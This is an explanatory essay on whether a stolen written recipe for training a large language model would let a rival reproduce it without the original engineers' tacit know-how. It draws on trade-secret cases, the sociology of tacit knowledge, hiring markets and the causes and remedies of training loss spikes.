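# Whether a written training recipe transfers without tacit engineering know-how

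## What a training recipe contains and what tacit knowledge is

A training recipe is the written record that a company produces when it trains a large language model. It includes the design notes, the code, and dated logs of the work. It covers the architecture (how the layers of the model fit together), the mixture of texts, the hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose, as opposed to numbers that the model learns), and the schedules on which those settings change. It does not include the trained weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces. Someone who steals the recipe therefore still has to train a model, while someone who steals the weights can run the model the same day.

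Whether that would work is disputed, because the engineers who trained the original also know things that are not in any document. Sociologists of science call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people or teams have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. The question is whether a rival organisation with the recipe but none of its authors could train an equivalent model, and whether it could do so at the first attempt. AI companies need some answer to decide what to secure, and governments need one to judge how long a technical lead would last after a theft.

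### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the main and costliest stage of training. Engineers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position it puts out a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how badly those predictions turned out:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

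Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on over n tokens. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 has a loss of about 11.5. At a loss of 2, the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of roughly one in seven. Training is meant to lower the loss, and engineers watch it for the whole run.

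The lowering happens in steps. For each optimizer step the computers run a batch of text, often millions of tokens, through the model and work out the gradient: for every weight, which way and how steeply the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Then the optimizer, the piece of code that makes the update, moves every weight a small distance downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

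Optimizers used in practice follow the same idea but replace the raw gradient with running averages of recent gradients. A training run over 15 trillion tokens, at 15 million tokens per step, takes a million steps.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and the loss can jump, sometimes without coming back down. A rate that is too low wastes weeks of computing. Engineers usually raise the rate from near zero over the first few thousand steps and then lower it on a schedule. The learning rate in a recipe is therefore a curve, and the right curve depends on model size, batch size and many other choices.

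Hardware fails during a run that lasts weeks or months, so the training code regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. After a crash, the engineers resume from the latest checkpoint (a restart). If the problem is in the training itself, they may return to an earlier checkpoint (a rollback) and perhaps skip some data or change a setting before continuing. Starting over from step zero discards all the training done so far.

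All this has to run on thousands of chips at once. The weights and optimizer averages of a trillion-weight model take up on the order of ten terabytes, and a single chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so engineers split the model across chips. They can put different layers on different chips or divide a single large matrix multiplication among several. They can also give many copies of the model different parts of the batch and average the gradients. Large runs combine these methods. The best combination depends on how fast the chips can exchange data, so a recipe written for one cluster has that cluster's layout built into it.

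Pretraining is followed by several stages, together called post-training, in which developers turn the text predictor into a model that follows instructions and works through problems. These stages have their own recipes.

### Three kinds of leak

Recipes can get out in versions that vary in completeness, and people who argue over whether "the recipe" would be enough may have different versions in mind.

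The thinnest kind of recipe is a paper-style description, such as the technical reports that companies publish. It gives the architecture, the number of weights, roughly what went into the data, the main hyperparameters and the final scores. It leaves out the filtering code and dozens of minor settings, and usually includes little about what failed. Much of the research behind a model can also be missing. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, put the computing cost of the final run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove or change one ingredient at a time to see what it does. Outside analysts estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues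 (2026), gives both figures. The ratio between them is not very informative, because they measure different things and much of the hardware served other purposes. Still, someone who copies the published design gets the choices that worked best without knowing which alternatives were tested or how much worse they performed.

Internal documents fill much of that gap. They can include exact settings, design memos, write-ups of failed experiments and notes on what went wrong in earlier runs. But a thief with these documents still lacks the code that determines what the settings mean. For example, weight decay is a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Some optimizer code multiplies it by the learning rate and some does not. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the two readings of "weight decay 0.1" differ by a factor of more than three thousand. Nobody at the original company would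 write down which one they meant, because everybody there used the same code.

The full repository removes that ambiguity. The thief has the training code, the configuration files, the data pipeline (the programs that collect, clean and mix the text) and the logs, which record the loss at every step and every restart and rollback. The thief still lacks the weights, by definition, as well as the cluster and any internal services the code depends on. The training text may well be missing too, since a repository can contain the programs that filter a copy of the web without containing the copy. The reasons for decisions are only partly recorded. A log may show that somebody rolled the run back by two thousand steps and lowered the learning rate, but not what that person had noticed or which other fixes they considered and rejected.

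Brass-Gershovich and colleagues approach the matter from the side of defence. Their subject is "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, and they point out that these do not sit in one place as weights do. Code lies on developers' hard drives, findings travel through documents and chat channels, and some of the knowledge is in the heads of researchers and executives. A training recipe is one of their own examples: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as existing at the same time as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' minds, so that a spy could get at it by copying files, by stealing papers or by getting somebody to talk. (They use "recipe" a little more broadly than the definition above, which stops at what is written.)

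Size also affects how easily knowledge leaks. A tuning trick fits into a few sentences of conversation. Participants in the workshop behind the RAND report thought that even something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could have leaked through a chat at a party. An end-to-end training pipeline, however, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise.

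A security team has to protect the knowledge in its staff's heads along with everything else, and that knowledge is the only part the rival could not obtain. The RAND report does not try to estimate how much of a recipe is known only to staff, though it does say in passing that a stolen recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

### The Ding and Li cases

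Two American court cases show what people have actually been accused of taking.

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while he was setting up an AI company in China. The pages described Google's own AI chips and its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In the terms used above, this was a leak of internal documents, but they were about the computing system Google trains models on. The published account of the charges does not mention any model's data mixture or hyperparameters.

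Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyer answered that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Ding had told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's system. He had every reason to exaggerate, but he had the documents on his computer and still presented his own ability as part of what he was selling.

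The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he was sentenced to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

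Xuechen Li is accused of taking something closer to a full repository. Li was one of the first twenty or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and had responsibilities across all of its technology. In July 2025 he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI sued him the next month for taking what its lawyers called the "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The company said that he had copied the files three days before he resigned and had later admitted the theft in a handwritten document. It also said that the secrets could save a competitor billions of dollars in research and "years of engineering effort", according to the trade site PPC Land, which quotes the complaint. This is xAI's own estimate of its losses, and no one has tested it.

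A judge barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and he never started. xAI then sued OpenAI as well. Its case eventually narrowed to one recruiting presentation in which Li allegedly disclosed post-training techniques for Grok 4, according to *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a page from Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that follows the litigation. The judge dismissed the suit for good on 15 June 2026. She held that even if Li had disclosed something, passively receiving a secret is not enough to make an employer liable.

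Neither case shows whether a stolen recipe works, because there is no public evidence that anybody trained a model from either set of files. Both men were also insiders, so a company that employed them would have had the documents and one of the engineers, which is more than the rival has. Future lawsuits are unlikely to settle the matter either, because it is hard to show from outside that a particular stolen file shaped a finished model, as Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Her best precedent is a case in which WeRide, a self-driving car developer, accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of taking source code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them had left, and WeRide's expert called that impossible without the code. If the expert was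 right, the stolen code transferred very quickly, but it went with people who already knew it.

### Tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can recognise a face among thousands but cannot say how. His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), uses the example of riding a bicycle. Physics provides a rule for staying upright that relates the curve of the rider's path to the angle of lean and the speed, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and learning it does not help a beginner to ride.

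Polanyi called very different things tacit knowledge. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, sorted them into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. They may be keeping it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or not realise that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thought that one could write down the rules of balance and a machine could follow them, but that people cannot apply them fast enough while riding. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and newcomers pick it up by living in that community. His example is riding in city traffic, which requires knowing when to give way and what a driver's glance means, and these conventions vary between countries.

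Collins's 1974 article *The TEA Set* is the founding case study in this literature. It follows British laboratories that tried to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had developed and made public in 1970. The physicists were competent and had the published articles, yet Collins found no group that had succeeded from written sources alone. Every group with a working laser had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who knew all about the laser but had never made one work was not enough, and even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

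Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge deliberately. Their laboratories were competitors, and a scientist might answer a visitor's questions truthfully without volunteering anything further. Other omissions were unintentional. For example, the length of an electrical lead between two components turned out to matter, but a circuit diagram doesn't specify it. Someone who worked from the diagram could place the parts too far apart and build a device that matched the diagram but did not lase. Builders who had copied a working laser had short leads whether or not they understood why.

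Collins studied only a few groups. Their contacts were not randomly assigned, so the laboratories with good connections may simply have had better physicists. But that difference in skill can't easily explain why no group succeeded using written sources alone, at least for a new device whose builders did not yet know which details mattered.

The word "tacit" can describe both knowledge that has not been written down and knowledge that cannot be. The importance of the lead's length was the first kind, because builders could state it in one sentence once they had grasped it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) quotes the standard definition in the literature on nuclear weapons, from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which covers both kinds: tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Better documentation can in principle capture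 all of the first kind, but not the second.

Very little of a training team's know-how looks somatic, because training a model takes little physical skill. Much of it looks relational, such as which warning on the monitoring screen everyone ignores, which version of weight decay the code uses, and why last year's team gave up on a promising idea. A team's shared sense of when a run is in trouble and whose judgement to trust may be closer to the collective kind. This sorting is an outsider's guess and could be wrong in either direction. If it is about right, a company that kept fuller records would leave less out of its recipe and would have more to lose if the recipe were stolen.

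The distinction helps the rival less than it might seem to, though. The rival has only what the authors had written by the day of the leak and cannot ask them for more. A fact they could have written in one sentence but didn't is as absent from the stolen files as knowledge that cannot be written down. The two differ in how the rival can recover them. Carrigan says tacit knowledge can be gained from a person who has it or through one's own experience and practice. The rival has only practice, which may take an afternoon of small experiments to recover a missing fact about a setting but years to develop a team's judgement.

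### First-attempt success

Practice involves failure, so the answer depends on how much the rival is allowed to fail. First-attempt success means that the rival reaches the original model's quality in its first full-scale run. The rival may use restarts and rollbacks, since the original team very likely needed them too, but it may not start over. Eventual success means that the rival reaches the same quality with as many fresh starts as it can pay for.

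A team can fail on its first attempt and still succeed eventually. The physicists Collins studied could take a failed laser apart and try again, and a number of them eventually built one that worked. Nearly all of them might have failed if judged on their first attempt. A full-scale pretraining run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a rival with one cluster and a deadline may get only one try, while a rival with more money and time may get several. Somebody who says that documents are not enough could mean that the rival will never succeed, or only that it will waste a run or two first. The second claim is much weaker, but evidence for it is often mistaken for evidence of the first.

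The standard is also more lenient than it sounds, because it counts only full-scale runs and lets the rival train as many small models beforehand as it likes. Developers do this anyway, in a scaling ladder, a series of ever larger trial models on which they test their choices before the full run. A rival with the original logs can compare its loss with the recorded curve for each trial model that has one. A rival with only a paper has a few final scores to aim at, and may not find out until late that something is off. The rival's chance of meeting the standard therefore depends a good deal on whether mistakes show up in small models, where they waste little compute, or only at full size.

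## Three answers: documents suffice, people are needed, or it depends on the recipient

People disagree about whether the rival would succeed. Some think the documents are enough, others think they are of little use without the engineers who wrote them, and others think it depends on who gets them. Hardly anyone quoted below was answering exactly this question. Most were arguing for better security, writing a manual or hiring staff, so comparing their arguments takes some reconstruction.

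### The case that documents suffice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that many of the AI industry's algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding (CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks many AI secrets would fit into a short conversation. He compares them in *Situational Awareness* (2024) to the secrets of quantitative trading firms, where people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would be enough to destroy their firm's edge.

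The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for RAND agreed, describing insights that could be shared in a 30-minute call. But the table of their expertise lists only one AI research specialist among twenty participants. Most of the others worked in security, so they knew more about how ideas leak than about what it takes to use them.

Aschenbrenner estimates that stealing the secrets would be worth as much to China as a cluster ten times larger, or more. He assumes that algorithmic progress runs at about half an order of magnitude a year, so each year the same result needs roughly a third as much computing as the year before. Two years of secrets are therefore worth a factor of ten. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use nearly the same rate, with the computing needed for a fixed result halving about every eight months. Aschenbrenner also takes for granted that the secrets would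 work as well for the thief as for their owner, which is the point in dispute.

A technique that fits in a few lines of code is easy to steal, but it is useful only to someone who already has a working training system. Amodei was worried about Chinese espionage in particular, and he said in the same conversation that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company like that could test a stolen technique straight away, whereas an organisation that has never trained a large model would have no system to test it in.

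Showing that a newcomer could also succeed requires a stronger premise, that code runs the same for anyone. A training program can't leave out a detail like the length of the lead in the TEA laser, because the computer needs an explicit instruction for every operation. With the full repository, the same data and the same hardware, the rival's computers would carry out essentially the same procedure even if nobody there understood it. xAI's estimate of what Xuechen Li's files would save a competitor rests on something like this premise. This is the best argument that documents suffice, but few thieves would have the repository, the data and a matching cluster all at once.

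The rest of the case is that most of the work behind a new model goes into finding out what works, and the rival can skip much of that. In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a discussion that OpenAI recorded in 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman asked how small an OpenAI team could retrain GPT-4 with everything the company now knew. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten people could do it. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that just finding out that someone else has done something makes it far easier to do.

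Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open models, think even fewer people are needed. Their manual, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), says that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. It advises readers to start from a proven design so that they inherit what other teams learned over years of trial and error. Established developers do this too. The Kimi K2 model, for example, started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3.

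Both figures give a number of people without specifying which people would be good enough. The five to ten at OpenAI would be among the most experienced in the world, and they could use the company's software and cluster and ask its other staff for help. The rival can easily hire ten engineers, but the disagreement is over whether those ten could do the same with only the documents.

### The case that people are needed

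Hugging Face's engineers also state the opposite view most clearly. Published reports "only show what worked", they write, and leave out the late-night debugging, the loss spikes and the bugs that damage a run unnoticed. The team had trained several families of models before SmolLM3, the model the playbook describes, and still had to restart its training run after one trillion of the planned eleven trillion tokens. They call training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expect a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year.

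The omissions matter less to a thief who has the internal logs. The point about practice is harder to answer, because reading a log does not give the thief the judgement of the team that wrote it.

OpenAI's staff described that kind of judgement in the GPT-4.5 discussion, which Glenn Lockwood quotes at length in his notes, *GPT-4.5*. Asked how often a run looks really bad and then turns out to be fine, one of them said about half the time. A team therefore has to judge which alarms are real faults, so that it catches those without repeatedly interrupting a healthy run. The staff also described a crash that occurred only once in every hundred or thousand steps. It would have been easy to dismiss, but the team made a discipline of not giving up on it. The rival could get some of this judgement from the logs, since a full loss curve would at least show whether the original run had a similar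 bump and recovered, but the logs would not cover a bump that the original run never had.

OpenAI had its own GPT-4 recipe but still ran into trouble training GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the team could not have trained the new model on precisely the same software stack because it needed more computing than one cluster could provide. At one point the projected finish was about two years away, but it moved closer as the team fixed problems during the run. This is good evidence that documents from one scale don't prevent problems at the next. It is weaker evidence about a rival that only wants to repeat GPT-4.5, because that rival would start with the fixes. How much they would help depends on how closely its cluster resembled OpenAI's.

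### What the market for researchers shows

Companies pay millions of dollars to hire researchers whose papers they can read for free. In 2025 top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year, and Google DeepMind offered some of its own researchers $20 million, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times. Top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $540,000. When Meta recruited for a new "superintelligence" team that year, its typical offer was $200 million over four years, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Meta had already lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek despite having what SemiAnalysis called "seemingly unlimited resources".

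The competition for talent has continued. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic in July 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's big internet companies within a year. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building unit alone, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

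DeepSeek is the most telling case because it publishes its methods and competitors still hired its staff. Tencent hired a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, and Xiaomi hired a main contributor to V3 for about ten million yuan a year. ByteDance reportedly offered nearly 100 million yuan (about $14 million) to the lead author of the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Wan Tiannan (2026) describes these moves in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* and quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money and resources are easy to come by, and that keeping the team stable is his biggest risk and the one interest he cannot give up.

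Employers have several other reasons to pay so much, so the pay is weaker evidence than it looks that documents are not enough. One reason is that hiring someone may be a legal way to obtain the documents. A September 2026 report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, carried by Wallstreetcn as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, describes the bidding as a purchase of recipes. According to the report, when a researcher leaves, the new employer gets the old team's experimental paths, records of failure and debugging experience. Some candidates give away technical details in the job interview, and whatever they can explain there, they could also have written down. If Amodei is right that a few lines of code can be worth $100 million, somebody who remembers two such secrets would be worth $200 million even without any skill that is hard to write down.

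Employers are also paying for future ideas. Shazeer co-invented the transformer and Jumper won a Nobel Prize, and their new employers presumably want more than an account of Google's recent work, whereas the rival only has to copy. Some hiring may also be meant to hurt a competitor. When researchers left the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher suggested to Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had seen a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising.

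The large offers are also weaker evidence than they seem that the researchers are indispensable. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information that researchers' pay is "quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres, on which he plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. An offer of $200 million is 0.2 per cent of $100 billion, so Meta would break even on a researcher who made $100 billion worth of data centres 0.2 per cent more productive. The offer could therefore make sense even if the researcher were not indispensable.

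These objections apply least to the DeepSeek hires, since at least part of the recipe was free. But DeepSeek published papers and weights, not its complete internal records, so the new employers may have been paying for the unpublished part. The market shows that experienced people are worth a great deal to companies that already have good engineers and plenty of papers. No company has openly tried working from a competitor's full repository without any of its staff, so the market can't show how well that would go.

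### The case that it depends on the recipient

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach their version of this answer by comparing stolen weights with a stolen insight. The weights are usable at once, whereas the insight gives what they call a "generative advantage", because thieves can use it in one model after another and adapt it to their own hardware. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that had stolen the technique before publication would have had no new model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Aschenbrenner similarly thought that GPT-4's weights without the recipe would not do much for China.

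The advantage exists only for a thief with what the RAND report calls "sufficient compute, data, and engineering talent". A thief without these could still sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use part of it to close a particular gap. Such a thief lacks what scholars of innovation call absorptive capacity, the skill and equipment a recipient already has for using outside knowledge.

This explains some of the disagreement. Amodei and Aschenbrenner were thinking of leading Chinese companies, which already train large models, and for them a few lines of code might well be enough. Hugging Face was writing for people who have chips and a dataset and want to know what to do next. Few organisations are in the first group. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks that only about a dozen companies in China can sustain heavy investment in pretraining, and a headhunter in the Wallstreetcn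 report estimates that about 200 people in the country could lead a large pretraining effort. Both figures are guesses by people who profit when talent is scarce. Even if they are right, a government that wanted to use a stolen recipe could probably give it to one of those dozen companies.

This answer is weak because of the word "sufficient". If it means "enough to carry out the recipe", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say how much talent is enough, and they deliberately don't measure the damage from any particular theft.

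A simple model makes the claim more definite. Suppose that a full-scale run meets n problems, each serious enough to ruin the result if nobody solves it. The documents contain a working remedy for a share w of them. The rival's own staff can solve any of the others in time with probability s. If the problems are independent, then:

chance of first-attempt success = (w + (1 − w) × s)ⁿ

Suppose a training run succeeds only if the team solves ten independent problems, and each problem has an 80 per cent chance of being covered by the documents. A rival whose engineers can solve half of the problems the documents miss would succeed about 35 per cent of the time. With the same documents, engineers who can solve 95 per cent of those problems would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The better team would succeed about 60 per cent of the time with no documents, while a team that could only follow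 instructions would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real problems are not independent, since a team that misses one subtle fault will probably miss the next. But the model shows how a modest difference in skill can become a large difference in outcome when a run depends on solving many problems.

Documents suffice only if n is close to zero or w is close to one. The original engineers are needed only if n is large, w is well below one, and other engineers' s is low. If s varies widely between organisations, the answer depends on the recipient.

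### The cruxes

Six questions would do most to settle the matter.

- Do teams that follow a recipe faithfully still meet the failures that its authors met? If the written settings prevent most of them, n is small and the rival hardly needs to be good at repairs. If the failures come from the hardware, the data or chance, the rival will meet its own.

- When something goes wrong, is the remedy in the documents? A fix that consists of a changed setting is easy to record. A fix that depends on recognising the fault in the first place may be useless to somebody who can't tell which fault they have.

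- Have outsiders succeeded? Some teams have trained good models from published recipes, which counts against the claim that the authors are indispensable. How much it counts depends on how experienced those teams were, how many runs they needed and whether they could ask the authors for help.

- Are other technologies a fair guide? Much of the evidence for tacit knowledge comes from laboratories and weapons programmes, where people had to handle materials and build equipment. Training is mostly software, so those cases may exaggerate the difficulty. On the other hand, a large cluster is a physical machine too, with faults of its own.

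- Can AI agents supply the missing skill? Agents that could diagnose a failing run would raise s, and would raise it most for the organisations with the weakest engineers. The choice of recipient would then matter less, provided that the recipient had the chips and the data.

- Is one failure fatal? A rival with a 35 per cent chance on each run would have about a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, and probably a better one in practice, because a team learns from a failed run.

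## Loss spikes: whether following the recipe prevents them

A loss spike is a sharp jump in the loss during training. Some spikes end within a few steps and do no visible harm, while others ruin the run. They are a good test of whether the rival can avoid the original team's failures by following its recipe, because engineers have worked on spikes for years and several teams have published what they tried.

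### Why the loss jumps

Some spikes begin in attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The model multiplies each token's internal representation x by two weight matrices, W_q and W_k, to get a query vector q and a key vector k. The attention score between two tokens is

score = q · k / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector, often 128. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

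share of token j = exp(score_j) / (exp(score₁) + exp(score₂) + …)

A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much attention, and one whose score is 20 higher gets nearly 500 million times as much. When scores are that far apart, softmax is saturated, meaning one token gets practically all the attention. Small changes in the scores then have practically no effect, and the gradient is too small to correct them much.

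Nothing in the formula keeps the scores small. The blog post *QK-Clip* explains the danger with an inequality:

|q · k| ≤ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ‖W_q‖ ‖W_k‖

Here ‖W‖ is the most that the matrix W can stretch a vector. Models usually rescale x to a standard size, so if the scores explode, the weight matrices must be growing out of control. This may only make one of the layer's many attention heads useless, but it can also make the gradient jump or training collapse.

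QK-norm deals with this by rescaling every query and key before the model multiplies them. If the entries of each vector have a root mean square of 1, each vector has length √d, so q · k cannot exceed d and the score cannot exceed √d, which is about 11 for d = 128. (Many versions also let the model learn a multiplier, so the ceiling can move.)

Another kind of spike starts in the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score z and uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Plain gradient descent would not push all the scores up or down together, because its corrections add up to zero across the vocabulary. But most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Common and rare tokens get different divisors, so the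 corrections no longer add up to zero and the average score drifts.

The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is dangerous in practice. Large runs do most of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which larger values are further apart. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and 1, which give them probabilities of 27 and 73 per cent. If both scores drift down by 1,025, the correct probabilities stay the same, but bfloat16 rounds both scores to −1,024, so the model gives each token 50 per cent.

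The usual remedy is z-loss, which Google introduced with its PaLM model in 2022. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss (the cross-entropy):

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (ln Z)², where Z = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …

A common value for λ is 0.0001. In the example above, the penalty is about 0.0002 for the original scores and about 105 for the drifted ones. The optimizer therefore pulls the scores back long before they drift that far.

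Adam can also cause a jump without any drift. It sets each weight's step by

step = learning rate × m / √v

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. At every step, v becomes β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × gradient². *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model with 70 billion weights, lists lag in these running averages among the causes of spikes. If the gradients suddenly grow, m catches up quickly while v still reflects the quieter past, so the steps come out too large. For example, suppose that a weight's gradient jumps tenfold and stays there, with m on its usual setting of 0.9. With β₂ = 0.999, the step is nearly five times its normal size ten steps later. With β₂ = 0.95, it is only about 8 per cent too large. The team behind a family of chemistry models stopped its spikes by lowering β₂ and changing where the layers normalise their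 inputs, according to *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025).

These remedies are all public, and many technical reports mention them. QK-norm and z-loss each take a few lines of code, and β₂ is a single number. Someone who stole the full repository would get them without needing to know why they are there.

They may not cover every cause, however. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2025) assume that spikes come from sudden growth in the gradient. They derive two conditions for keeping it small, which roughly mean that each layer should add little to the signal that bypasses it, and their experiments support this. A simpler possibility is that the optimizer overshoots. In a valley with curvature c, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηc, so if ηc is greater than 2, each step lands further away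 than the last. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with only two weights, in which the loss rises tenfold within two steps and then settles in a flatter valley. That would explain why many spikes go away on their own. But the paper lists as an open problem whether the spikes in large runs work this way.

### Failures that arrive late

The drift in the output layer can take a long time to do damage. Chen and colleagues trained models of 28 million to 1.4 billion weights, all with QK-norm, at high learning rates so that small models would show the problems of large ones. They trained some models of 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the number given by the usual rule for using compute efficiently. In one comparison, two models with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training. Then the model with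 the higher rate stopped improving, and its loss rose steadily and never came back down. Chen and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike.

To find the cause, the researchers trained models of 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the output layer. With 32-bit arithmetic, all five runs at a learning rate of 0.1 finished normally. With the usual mixed precision, which stores weights in 32 bits but multiplies in bfloat16, all five failed at that rate, as did two of five at 0.03. When the output layer also stored its weights in bfloat16, four of five failed even at 0.003. Rounding error in the output scores grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

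Until then, the loss looked almost normal, because a rounding error does no harm while it is small compared with the differences between scores. An engineer who plotted the size of the scores would have seen them growing, but they also grew in the 32-bit runs that finished normally, so this warning sign is hard to interpret without experience.

Shorter trial runs would not necessarily have helped either. When Chen and colleagues trained the same small model on 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens, the shorter runs ended before the serious trouble began. Trial models on a scaling ladder usually train on far fewer tokens than the final model, so a rival could complete every trial without seeing the problem, then lose the full-scale run after most of the computing was done.

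The fix is nevertheless written down. z-loss prevented the late failures in all five runs of the precision experiment, and so did two alternatives that stop the average from drifting. A rival who copies the z-loss setting gets this protection, unless someone removes it because the trial runs went fine without it. However, z-loss failed at the highest learning rates in a separate test. The learning rates in these experiments were also far higher than in real large runs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models.

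### Skipping the bad batch

PaLM had 540 billion weights, and its loss spiked about twenty times during training. Chen and colleagues recount how Google's engineers responded: they went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the batches of text around the spike. Bad text seems the obvious explanation, but the engineers also replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur. The trouble therefore came from the combination of a batch with the state of the model at that moment. (Noisy data can cause spikes as well. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two of them to text such as a single token repeated over and over.)

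Developers still use versions of this remedy. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about a Chinese model with 300 billion weights, distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass within a few steps, from wide ones, which can lower test scores almost to chance. When the training system detects a spike, it skips that update and mixes the batch back in later. The developers found it difficult to eliminate spikes completely, but the method reduced the damage.

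Chen and colleagues tested whether skipping batches fixes the underlying problem, this time with short spikes from which the run recovers. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored the optimizer to its earlier state, but more spikes soon followed. They also examined the worst prediction in one spike, where the model should have followed "Command" with "ery" to make "Commandery". The loss on that token was 610, and it fell to about 13 when they replaced "Command" with a comma. The text was normal, so a filter could not have identified it for removal.

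Postponing spikes may still be enough to finish a run. Google completed PaLM's training by skipping batches when the loss spiked, and if each skip gains thousands of steps, doing it twenty times is practical. Chen and colleagues' models spiked again much sooner, but their learning rates were extreme.

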